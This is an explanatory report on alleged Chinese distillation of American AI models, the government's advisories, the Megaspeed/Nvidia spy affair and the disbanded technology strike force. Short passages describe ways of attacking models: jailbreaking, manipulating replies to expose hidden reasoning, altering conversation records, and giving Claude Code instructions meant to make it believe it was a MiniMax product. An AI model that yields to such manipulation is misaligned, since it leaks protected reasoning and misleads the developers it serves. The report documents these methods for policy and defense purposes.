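Anthropic published the fullest account on February 23. It had found three campaigns, which together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

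| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was trying to improve |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies that avoid politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use and image recognition |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. That helps explain why counting requests one account at a time doesn't catch a distiller. The totals are also a poor guide to the harm. DeepSeek's share was about 1% of the exchanges, yet that was 30 times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers had used.

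Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to each request to work out who was behind them. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's requests while they were still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to the new one within 24 hours.

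Anthropic was highly confident in these findings, and other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. But Anthropic didn't publish the data, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with all three companies and used the findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. Its claim that the apparent success of Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on American models therefore needs independent confirmation.

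### The White House memorandum

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum on distillation. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", run mainly from China, to distill the leading American models. The campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get around a model's restrictions.

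Kratsios conceded that the copies do not fully match the originals, though they cost far less to develop, according to The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026). He also raised a safety concern, writing in a passage quoted by ASIS International that distillation lets a developer leave out the protections in the original model.

He made four promises, which New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) set out. The government would:

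- tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts, including the tactics and the actors
- help the companies coordinate their defenses
- develop best practices with them
- look at ways to hold the foreign actors accountable

The promise to tell companies about the actors comes closer to a warning than anything in the public text of Biden's 2024 memorandum. But Kratsios set no deadline for it and named no Chinese companies himself. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, enjoyed the "governmental fist-shaking" but doubted it would frighten China's AI laboratories. An expert who spoke to O'Brien of the Associated Press thought the government could usefully help American developers share information and coordinate. The expert also suspected that Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before visiting Beijing in May.

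The State Department then told its diplomats in a cable to raise distillation with foreign officials, according to TechRadar. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named in February. In June, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's newest models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. That month, Trump also singled out distillation in his memorandum NSPM-11 as an issue the new partnerships with companies should address.

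It is not publicly known whether officials gave any developer a private warning under the first of Kratsios's promises.

### What the agencies alleged in September

The NSA, CISA and the FBI published their joint advisory on September 8. They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The table summarizes the allegations.

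| Company | Period | American models it allegedly used | What it allegedly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Several Claude and Gemini models, and the programming tool Claude Code | M2 |
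| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine versions of Claude and GPT | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The NSA, CISA and the FBI also said that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own programming and gave it instructions meant to convince it that it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies concluded that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' work rather than a supplement. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had disclosed in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies offered no estimate of their own, as SecureWorld noted in *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

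### What was new in the advisory

Much of the advisory repeats what developers had already disclosed. Anthropic's February post described both the prompts asking for written-out reasoning and MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. The agencies cited industry disclosures for the size of the proxy networks. Their total of "millions" of exchanges is less precise than Anthropic's count for three companies.

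The 2026 warnings added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the companies Anthropic had named. They also combined information about activity against four American developers, each of which sees only its own customers.

The most interesting additions concern the Chinese companies' internal operations. The agencies described systems that sent requests by the cheapest route, switched to another when a developer blocked one, and automatically removed identifying data. StepFun spread work across a pool of employees' accounts. Some companies tested the answers they received to detect whether the American developer had begun to tamper with them. An American developer can see requests arrive, but it normally can't see the software that sends them or the tests that follow. The agencies did not explain how they learned these details. They may have intercepted messages, and they could also have pieced some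 of it together from public papers and job advertisements like those Reuters read.

Parts of the advisory look careless. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used the 12 listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But two of those models came out later, OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. None of the four Claude models on the list existed when DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to R1 and V3, but in that case their dates are wrong.

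The list for Moonshot has similar flaws. It counts one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download for free, so using it requires no fake account. These errors make the details harder to trust, though they don't disprove the main allegation. The agencies also published little of the evidence behind those details.

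The claim about the Chinese government is weaker still. The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of 55% to 80%. Awareness also implies little, since any Chinese official who followed the news in February would have known of Anthropic's accusations. SecureWorld noted that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state had directed or coordinated the campaigns.

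### The advice to developers

The agencies recommended three defenses, beginning with better detection. A developer can look for accounts that use far more than is normal for their subscription, or that reach their usage limit on the first day. It can also compare accounts, because a distiller's accounts often share registration details, payment methods or timing. Anthropic had been doing much of this since at least February, so the advice was probably more useful to smaller developers and to cloud companies that resell access.

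Their second suggestion was to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers. The model might reason in less depth or reach the answer by a different but still correct route, making its output less useful for training. The developer would not tell the customer, since a distiller who knew would open another account.

This could work well, but it could also hurt innocent customers. A bank that tests a model with thousands of similar questions may look much like a distiller, and it would never learn why its answers had got worse. The agencies said developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any change, but that only helps if the developer can identify them. Limiting an account's speed, or asking a suspicious customer to prove its identity, would be fairer because the customer would notice and could object.

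Finally, the agencies wanted AI developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. They did not say who should organize this or what legal protection the participants would have. Lawyers can't be sure that distillation counts as a cyber threat under the 2015 information-sharing law. Antitrust law also remains a worry, though *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) says a proposed bill would ease it. Kratsios had promised in April to help with coordination, and the agencies were still recommending it five months later.

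### Who warned whom

The public evidence strongly suggests that the companies warned the government. OpenAI spoke about DeepSeek 20 months before the advisory and wrote to Congress seven months before it. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". The agencies then confirmed the pattern, described it more broadly and gave it official standing. The agencies may have known earlier and said so privately, but neither they nor the developers have claimed this.

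The companies were also faster than the agencies, which matters because a distiller can move to a new model in a day. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still underway. The advisory came out more than six months after Anthropic's post, and nearly two years after the date the agencies gave for the first campaigns.

The agencies' warning named companies and models, which is unusually precise for a public document. But Moonshot does not open accounts under its own name, so a security team cannot block it by searching for "Moonshot". The team needs the payment details, internet addresses and patterns of use that connect the accounts. For that reason, Anthropic's indicators probably helped other developers more than the warning did, though the indicators are not public.

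An official accusation is still useful. Before September, a skeptical foreign official could dismiss the complaints as coming from competitors. Three agencies with their own sources are harder to dismiss, and a government considering sanctions needs a case that doesn't rely on a company's word. The advisory also went to everyone at once, so a small developer got the same information as OpenAI.

### What changed afterward

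The developers kept improving their defenses. On September 30, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it traced the campaign back to the first week of July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the model's replies to make it reproduce the reasoning. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

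Anthropic announced new safeguards in October. One stops users from altering the record of an earlier conversation, which had been a way to draw out a model's reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic had reason to try new measures because, if the agencies are right, Moonshot distilled a Claude model released after Anthropic publicly accused the company in February.

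There is some evidence that the defenses now work. Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, though it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23. One anonymous person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI did not comment. The advisory may have encouraged American developers to tighten their systems, but they had started doing so long before it was issued.

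There is little public evidence that developers are sharing more with each other. Anthropic's promise to pass on indicators came in February, before both the memorandum and the advisory, and the government does not appear to have opened a channel for distillation warnings since.

As far as is publicly known, the government has not punished anyone specifically for distillation. Zhou reported that by mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any of the accused companies on its Entity List for it. American suppliers generally need a license to export to companies on that list. Just Security published a proposal to start with the Entity List and move to financial sanctions if the distillation continued, because technical defenses alone had not been enough. The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers starting November 19.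 This also makes distillation harder, because training a student model takes chips, but the rule applies to Chinese developers whether or not they have distilled anything.

Congress has two main proposals, neither of which appears to have become law. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22, the day before Kratsios's memorandum. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members introduced in October, would have a federal standards agency define a distillation attack and write voluntary guidance on preventing one, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

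Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican and one of the October bill's sponsors, thinks China is deliberately staying six to 12 months behind while American companies pay for the research. He estimated that following costs China 5% to 10% of what those companies spend. The standards agency may find it harder to define an attack than Harrigan expects, because it has to distinguish one from the copying and sharing that researchers do every day.

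### Is it theft?

China's embassy in Washington called the April memorandum's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The embassy also said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. A US official told Reuters that when Commerce Department officials raised the matter privately in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

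None of the six companies appears to have published a detailed answer to the advisory. Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not respond when Reuters asked about their researchers' papers.

Anthropic acknowledged that leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the agencies called distillation legitimate and useful. Fortune (2026) described a debate over where standard practice ends and theft begins. The companies mainly object to distillation without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, so a customer who does this breaks a contract. Reuters reported that distillation is not illegal.

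Whether the Chinese campaigns also broke the law depends on their methods. Copyright probably won't help the developers, because in the US it protects only work by human authors. Trade secret law may be more promising. It allows a competitor to take apart a product it has bought to learn how it works, but forbids obtaining a secret through misrepresentation. Reasoning that a developer deliberately hides might count as a secret, though answers it sells to any customer hardly do. The developers' best argument is that a company misrepresents itself when it opens thousands of accounts under false names to get at this hidden reasoning, but that covers much less than everything they call theft.

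Critics also accuse the developers of hypocrisy. Artists, authors and news organizations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission or payment. The comparison is partly fair and makes the developers' moral outrage hard to sympathize with, but it doesn't excuse the fake accounts.

Espionage is a different accusation, and the public evidence doesn't support it. In the documents that Reuters reviewed, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper but does not tell companies to use American models. A private company that copies a competitor for its own profit, even with its government's approval, is not doing what Xu Yanjun did when he targeted GE Aviation as a Chinese intelligence officer. Evidence that Chinese officials ordered or paid for the copying would support the accusation, and the NSA is the agency most likely to find it.

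How much American developers are losing is also uncertain. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, giving as much weight to engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The delays reported in November offer some support for both views. Z.AI seems to have needed answers from American models for its largest model. Moonshot, by contrast, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas chips.

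## Nvidia, Megaspeed and the suspected Chinese intelligence contact

A Chinese company that has collected a million of Claude's answers still needs chips to train a model on those answers. The most sought-after chips come from Nvidia, the American company that designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) most AI developers use to train and run their models. Even Google, which makes its own AI chips, rents out Nvidia's through its cloud service. Anyone close to Nvidia's management could therefore learn what its next chips will do and which AI developers have ordered the most.

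On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore company Megaspeed, was sending information to Beijing. Their surveillance showed that she had developed a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to a summary of the Times report in *'Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot'* (2026). The two are not related, and prosecutors have charged neither of them. The Chinese government denies that Alice Huang was a spy, according to The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026).

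Google and OpenAI discovered their problems themselves. If the reporting on Nvidia is right, the government knew of that case roughly a year before the public did, so it is a better test of whether agencies pass on what they know.

### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed is a cloud company that rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that it started buying Nvidia's chips in 2024 and went on to buy billions of dollars' worth, which surprised many in the industry because it had no visible record in the field. *Megaspeed's megafast money* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) cites Singapore government records showing that the company's assets grew from $75 in 2022 to nearly $3 billion in 2024. Alice Huang belonged to a group of companies and investors around Shanghai and Zhejiang Province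 that had moved from mobile games into data centers. TechSpot reported that the group had also invested in a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a major maker of military technology.

Alibaba was one of Megaspeed's customers. American export rules keep Nvidia's best data center chips out of China, but a Chinese company can use them remotely. Its engineers send code and data over the internet to a data center in another country, such as Malaysia, train the model there and download the finished weights. This was generally legal until the November 2026 restrictions on overseas data centers.

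Smuggling the chips into China is illegal, and American investigators suspect that Megaspeed was involved in that too. A Tom's Hardware article values the allegedly smuggled chips at $2 billion. Megaspeed says it did nothing wrong.

Jensen Huang also defended the company at first. In an interview on October 29, he said that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's use of its GPUs and "counted every one", according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). Such a count can show that the chips are in the right building on the day of the visit, but not who is renting them or who supplied the customer's money.

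### Why smuggling is also a job for spy-catchers

Export officials use the term "diversion" for a permitted buyer passing goods on to someone who isn't allowed to have them. They look for it mainly by checking invoices and shipping records and by inspecting sites. If a foreign government is helping the buyer, the paperwork may look correct, and the best evidence may be an intercepted conversation or a secret report on who controls the company. Intelligence agencies are more likely to have such evidence than the Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules but isn't one of the 18 members of the intelligence community.

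A large customer also has a good excuse to meet the seller's executives. A customer spending billions can ask about future chips, delivery dates and even the seller's checks against smuggling without seeming odd. The same relationship can therefore serve both smuggling and spying. A seller that knows only about a smuggling inquiry may check its shipments but still talk freely to the customer.

Something like this may have happened at Nvidia. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. An unnamed Commerce official said that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators about the case in August 2025, writing that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had given permission. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that the staff declined to meet and that Kessler told them to handle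 the case "strictly by the book". If that account is right, Nvidia knew more than a year before the Times report that its customer was under investigation, though it may not have known anything about espionage.

### What the agencies reportedly knew

Almost everything known about the intelligence comes from unnamed officials. By their account, American agencies kept Alice Huang under electronic surveillance for at least a year. The agencies concluded that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to learn about American AI chips, and possibly to get Jensen Huang to push for selling China the most advanced ones. They did not believe he knew she might be gathering information for China, according to *House chairs ask Jensen Huang to explain reported spy link* (Constantin, 2026).

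Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, told the Times that Jensen Huang was an obvious person to influence because he "wields a lot of power". Huang had spent years asking Washington to let Nvidia sell more in China, and the size of the market is enough to explain why, so his lobbying does not show whether she succeeded in influencing him. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said that customers do not ask the company to press for changes in chip policy, and that it does not share classified information with them.

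Megaspeed's rapid growth is a reason for some doubt. Tatlow and Feng considered it "really bad tradecraft" for an intelligence operation, because money on that scale attracts attention. This is a stronger argument against the idea that the ministry created Megaspeed than against the reported finding about Alice Huang, because a businesswoman can build a company for profit and still report to an intelligence service.

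The table shows who reportedly learned what, and when.

| Date | Reported event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | Commerce and Justice Departments |
| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help with its own investigation | Singapore |
| October 2025 | Officials brief Trump on Jensen Huang's relationship with a presumed spy | Unnamed sources |
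| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request, and the case moves there | Unnamed sources |
| Spring 2026 | A highly classified memo about the relationship reaches senior officials | Unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefs Trump on the way to China | Unnamed sources; Trump denies knowing then |

Rubio, who is also the national security adviser, oversaw the memo's drafting. Jan Goldman, a former intelligence official who teaches at The Citadel, dates the memo to late March in an article republished by Factkeepers as *A Counterintelligence Expert Wonders Why the FBI and CIA Didn’t Stop Jensen* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick received it in May, according to YAC News' *Lutnick reportedly resisted blacklisting Nvidia customer Megaspeed despite intelligence warnings* (2026). Both dates can be right if the memo took weeks to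 circulate.

The accounts of what Trump knew cannot all be right. The Times reported that Rubio learned during a refueling stop in Alaska that Jensen Huang would be joining the president's trip to China, and briefed Trump on the intelligence. One source gave CNN the same account. Trump was asked on November 9 whether he knew at the time and replied, "No, I didn't hear about it then." His answer also conflicts with the report of an October 2025 briefing, since he would have known in May if he had been briefed in October. The memo and any notes of the briefings are secret, so outsiders can't determine which account is right.

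If the Alaska story is accurate, the president's security adviser learned only during the journey that the man in the memo was coming along. That would also suggest the warning did not circulate well within the government, a separate problem from getting it to Nvidia.

Singapore, where Megaspeed has its headquarters, told The Washington Post that it had received "limited information or assistance" from the Americans, according to Public Trust Tracker.

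### Did anyone warn Nvidia?

Probably no agency gave Nvidia or Jensen Huang a defensive briefing about Alice Huang before the Times published its report. There is no public evidence of such a briefing, and no official has claimed to have given one.

Jensen Huang said on October 29 that the government had not informed him of its suspicions. About a week later, Rizzo told Semafor that Nvidia was confident the government "would let us know" if it believed someone was a threat to American industry. Rizzo's statement implies, without saying so directly, that Nvidia had received no warning. It could equally suggest that the government's silence cleared Alice Huang.

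Jensen Huang's word alone would be weak evidence, because in the October interview he also described his dealings with her as "completely normal", and on November 8 he admitted having been unfaithful to his wife. But the government's behavior supports him on this point. Officials have faced weeks of criticism for not acting, and a dated record of a warning would be the easiest way to answer it.

The FBI does not seem to have followed up with him afterward either. According to Curlee (2026), he testified that its agents had never questioned him. Curlee described the normal response as an interview, a search of the target's devices and a damage assessment. Trump said on November 9 that the FBI was "looking into" a matter involving Jensen Huang. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has confirmed an investigation of him.

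An agency could have told someone else at Nvidia, such as the chief security officer, and asked for secrecy. The company's top lawyer, Tim Teter, seems to have known little. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, interviewed Teter and said he believed him to be "truthfully not aware" of the affair.

The closest thing to a public warning came from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, who had cautioned Jensen Huang against traveling to China in July 2025. But his advice was general, and Huang could not have learned anything from it about a particular customer in Singapore.

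In May 2026, while Jensen Huang was in China with the president, Alice Huang asked him for a job in government relations at Nvidia, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat who described Teter's testimony to reporters. The job could have put her close to Nvidia's discussions with American officials about export rules. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang told Teter about the request, and that Meeks understood Teter had advised against it. Alice Huang does not appear to have got the job. The memo had been written by then, but as far as is known, Nvidia's lawyer had to judge the request without having been warned of its contents.

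### Reasons to stay silent

When agencies withhold a warning, it is usually to protect a source or build a case, and both reasons were especially strong here. The agencies were listening to Alice Huang's communications, and the person they would have had to warn was talking to her. Even if he told her nothing, she might have noticed that he had become more guarded. The Justice Department was also running a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which Nvidia supplied. Prosecutors don't normally explain their suspicions to a company whose records and employees they may need as evidence.

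It was also hard to know whom to tell. In the Singapore dinner case, the FBI could talk to the company's security chief about an engineer. But a security chief who learns that the chief executive is the target has to confront him or go to the board, and either step could make the secret public.

Politics may also have played a part. The Times reported that Trump chose not to act on the intelligence because he was wary of disrupting Nvidia's chip sales, which support the stock market, and of complicating trade with China. Jensen Huang is a close ally of the president, and Nvidia gave $25 million toward the new White House ballroom. Raw Story's *'Where was the FBI?'* (2026) cites a report by CNN's Jamie Gangel that Huang's ties to Trump may have affected how the FBI handled the concerns. Figliuzzi (2026), a former FBI counterintelligence chief, called Trump's reported inaction a bigger story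 than the affair in *The Nvidia Honeypot*. These reports do not show that anyone ordered the bureau to hold back.

Protecting the surveillance could justify waiting a few months to warn the executive. It is less convincing as the full explanation for a year's delay, during which he joined the president's delegation to Beijing. The FBI could also have warned him without mentioning the surveillance. An agent could have given him a routine briefing on how Chinese intelligence approaches executives through their customers, then asked about his own contacts.

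Jensen Huang had a security clearance, so the secrecy rules that complicate most warnings to companies need not have stopped officials from warning him. Clearance applicants must also list close contacts with foreign nationals. Huang told senators that he had not reported Alice Huang to the government because his attorneys had advised him that he didn't have to list her. If he had listed her, officials would have had an ordinary reason to question him about her.

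The Commerce Department could also have sent a signal by putting Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports. Lutnick reportedly resisted that after receiving the memo, and by mid-November his department had gone more than a year without adding any company to the list. On November 16, Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." The government has since blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026). An earlier listing might also have alerted Alice Huang, but to the smuggling inquiry rather than the surveillance.

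### The inquiries in Congress

The Republican chairmen of the House China, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees wrote to Jensen Huang in early November to request a closed briefing on November 18. They wanted to discuss Nvidia's protections against espionage and his contacts with Alice Huang, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026).

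Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation on November 8. Jensen Huang then resigned over what he later called a code of conduct violation, but the board reinstated him on November 23, after pressure from Trump and before lawmakers could question him. Trump wrote that the government had "no reason to believe" Huang's return endangered national security, and that the Justice Department had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. However, a person can be a foreign intelligence service's target, or even its unwitting source, without committing a crime. Six days before Trump's statement, the Justice and Commerce departments had announced that Justice was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

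House members interviewed Jensen Huang in private for nearly 12 hours on December 1 and Teter for nine hours the next day. Mast accused the chief executive of "willful blindness" and said that Teter had "absolutely" contradicted him. One dispute was over who ran Nvidia's compliance program, which is supposed to keep its chips from forbidden buyers. Jensen Huang had named Teter, but Teter said it wasn't really him and described a group of about 52 people, and Meeks concluded that nobody was in charge.

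When a company has 52 people involved in compliance and no one clearly in charge, the FBI has no obvious person to warn, and a tip about a customer could easily get lost.

Jensen Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He conceded that smugglers had probably taken Nvidia's chips into China, but insisted he had no evidence that Alice Huang was a spy or involved in the smuggling, according to an Associated Press report in JC Post's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026). In his prepared statement, he also denied giving her confidential information. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, asked about the phone and laptop that Alice Huang had had access to. He said he had returned them to Nvidia and would "love to cooperate" with a forensic examination. An examination might show whether anyone had copied files or installed spying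 software, though more than a month had passed since the Times report.

Senators also asked about the government's role. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, wanted to know "who knew what and when they knew it". Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, its senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Mast has accused a top Commerce official of helping Nvidia get around export controls, but the department says it followed the rules.

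Goldman complained in the Factkeepers article that lawmakers were paying too much attention to Nvidia and Commerce and too little to the FBI and the CIA, which have thousands of people working on counterintelligence. He took Trump's statements to imply that nobody had given a warning. The reported memo suggests that someone in the government did, but that nobody passed the warning on to Nvidia. To find out why, the committees would have to question the officials who read the memo.

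### New security jobs at Nvidia

Jensen Huang told senators that he had to take security "more seriously" because Nvidia, which began by making chips for games, had become important to geopolitics. The company is hiring a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence. Its chief security officer will now report directly to Huang.

The new jobs should give the FBI clearer contacts, but those contacts will only be useful if the government has information to share. Some executives find the government's help against foreign spies one-sided, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*.

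The security chief's new reporting line would help with most threats, because urgent warnings would reach the chief executive quickly. It would be awkward in a case like this one, where the warning is about the chief executive. But when the board reinstated Jensen Huang, Nvidia announced that the compliance officer would report to the board's corporate governance committee. An agency with a similar warning in the future could ask that officer to take it to the directors without going through the chief executive.

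## The technology-theft strike force and what followed it

The Megaspeed inquiry began at the Commerce Department in 2024 and reportedly moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. Since February 2023 the two departments had run a joint team, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, to work on such cases. The Trump administration later disbanded it. In the fall of 2026 the administration signed an accord with six companies and created two new AI bodies, but it did not explicitly give any of them the job of protecting AI developers from foreign spies.

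### How the strike force worked

Matthew Olsen, who had ended the China Initiative a year earlier, led the strike force with Matthew Axelrod, the head of export enforcement at Commerce. It also included the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations (which investigates smuggling) and 14 federal prosecutors' offices in 12 metropolitan areas, according to the Department of Commerce's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. One of those areas was San Jose, in a district that also covers San Francisco and therefore includes Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Seattle, which is home to Amazon and is the nearest big city to Microsoft, was not on the original list.

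The strike force's main job was to enforce export laws, and AI was among the technologies it was supposed to keep from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. This work overlaps with catching spies because export controls cover technical data as well as goods. An engineer who sends chip designs to China may be breaking export law, trade secret law or both.

The two departments also promised to build cases from "all-source intelligence", which combines secret reports with public and commercial information. They did not publish their procedure, but in a hypothetical case, the NSA might learn that a trading company in Malaysia is buying servers for a Chinese military laboratory. Commerce analysts would search export filings for the company and find its American supplier. FBI agents would then interview the supplier and use a warrant to obtain emails, giving prosecutors evidence they could show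 a jury. The NSA's report might never appear in court. If prosecutors did need it, a 1980 law allows a judge to approve an unclassified summary instead, much like a tearline.

The Commerce Department can act when prosecutors can't, such as when the suspect is abroad. It can put a company on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to it, and either step takes less proof than a conviction. But an export ban can alert someone the FBI is about to arrest. A joint team can decide whether the ban or the arrest should come first.

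The strike force was also supposed to partner with companies, though the announcement gave no details. A chipmaker had reason to be careful, because agents asking about a shipment might regard the company as a victim, a witness or a suspect. Even so, their questions could serve as a warning, since they would reveal which customer interested the government. No count of these contacts appears to be public.

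### Twenty-five cases

The strike force had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, according to IANS's summary of a New York Times investigation. The Times called this a 50% increase, but IANS did not give the starting point. That averages slightly more than one case a month, or fewer than two for each of the original 14 offices. The number is modest, but these investigations take years, and some end in an export ban instead of a criminal charge.

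Much of the strike force's work had nothing to do with AI. In May 2023 the Justice Department announced the first five cases. Two concerned alleged networks buying technology for Russia, and another involved material for Iranian missiles. The other two were against engineers accused of taking source code from American companies.

One of those engineers was Weibao Wang, who had worked on Apple's self-driving car project. Prosecutors said he accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company in November 2017 and stayed at Apple for more than four months without mentioning it. After he left, Apple checked its records and found that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days there. When agents searched his home in June 2018, he told them he had no plans to travel, but he flew to China that night.

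The government made the charges against Wang public almost five years later, when he was out of reach. The strike force did not exist when he escaped in 2018, so it was not to blame. His case shows that the total of 25 includes investigations that others had started.

The most important case for AI developers was that of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer. When the Justice Department announced his arrest in March 2024, it credited the strike force with coordinating the case. Google had found the missing files and caught Ding by itself before the government contributed, as Apple had with Wang.

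It is unclear how many of the other 23 cases concerned AI, because the departments do not appear to have published a full list by technology. There is also no public example of the strike force warning an AI developer about a theft before it happened, which is not surprising because its announced purpose was to investigate and punish.

### The disbanding

Six people told the Times that the administration had disbanded the strike force. The newspaper's wider investigation drew on court filings and over 20 interviews, some with people who had worked in law enforcement. Six sources are good evidence that the strike force closed, though former officials may resent the closing of a program they had worked on. The White House did not deny the closure in its reply, as quoted by IANS.

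No official appears to have announced when or why the strike force closed. It still existed two weeks into Trump's second term, since the Justice Department credited it again when announcing new charges against Ding on February 4, 2025. The next day Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, disbanded the department's task force on foreign influence and another that pursued the assets of Russian oligarchs, because she wanted more work on drug cartels. Her orders did not mention the technology strike force, so it may have closed later for the same reason or a different one.

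A White House official told the Times that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology from foreign adversaries. The record partly supports this. Ding's conviction, the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan and the distillation advisory all came in 2026. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a chip-smuggling case in Texas, in which a businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to a scheme involving at least $160 million in Nvidia chips.

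These examples suggest that a Times subheading saying the administration "showed little interest" needs qualification. But the reply did not explain why closing the strike force would help, and the Commerce Department's record is weaker than the Justice Department's, given its long pause in adding companies to the Entity List.

The practical effect of the closure is hard to judge. The FBI, the Commerce Department and the prosecutors' offices still exist, and any prosecutor can still call an export official. But they have lost a standing arrangement with regular training and named leaders who were accountable for the results. A prosecutor handling their first chip case may now have to work out whom to call.

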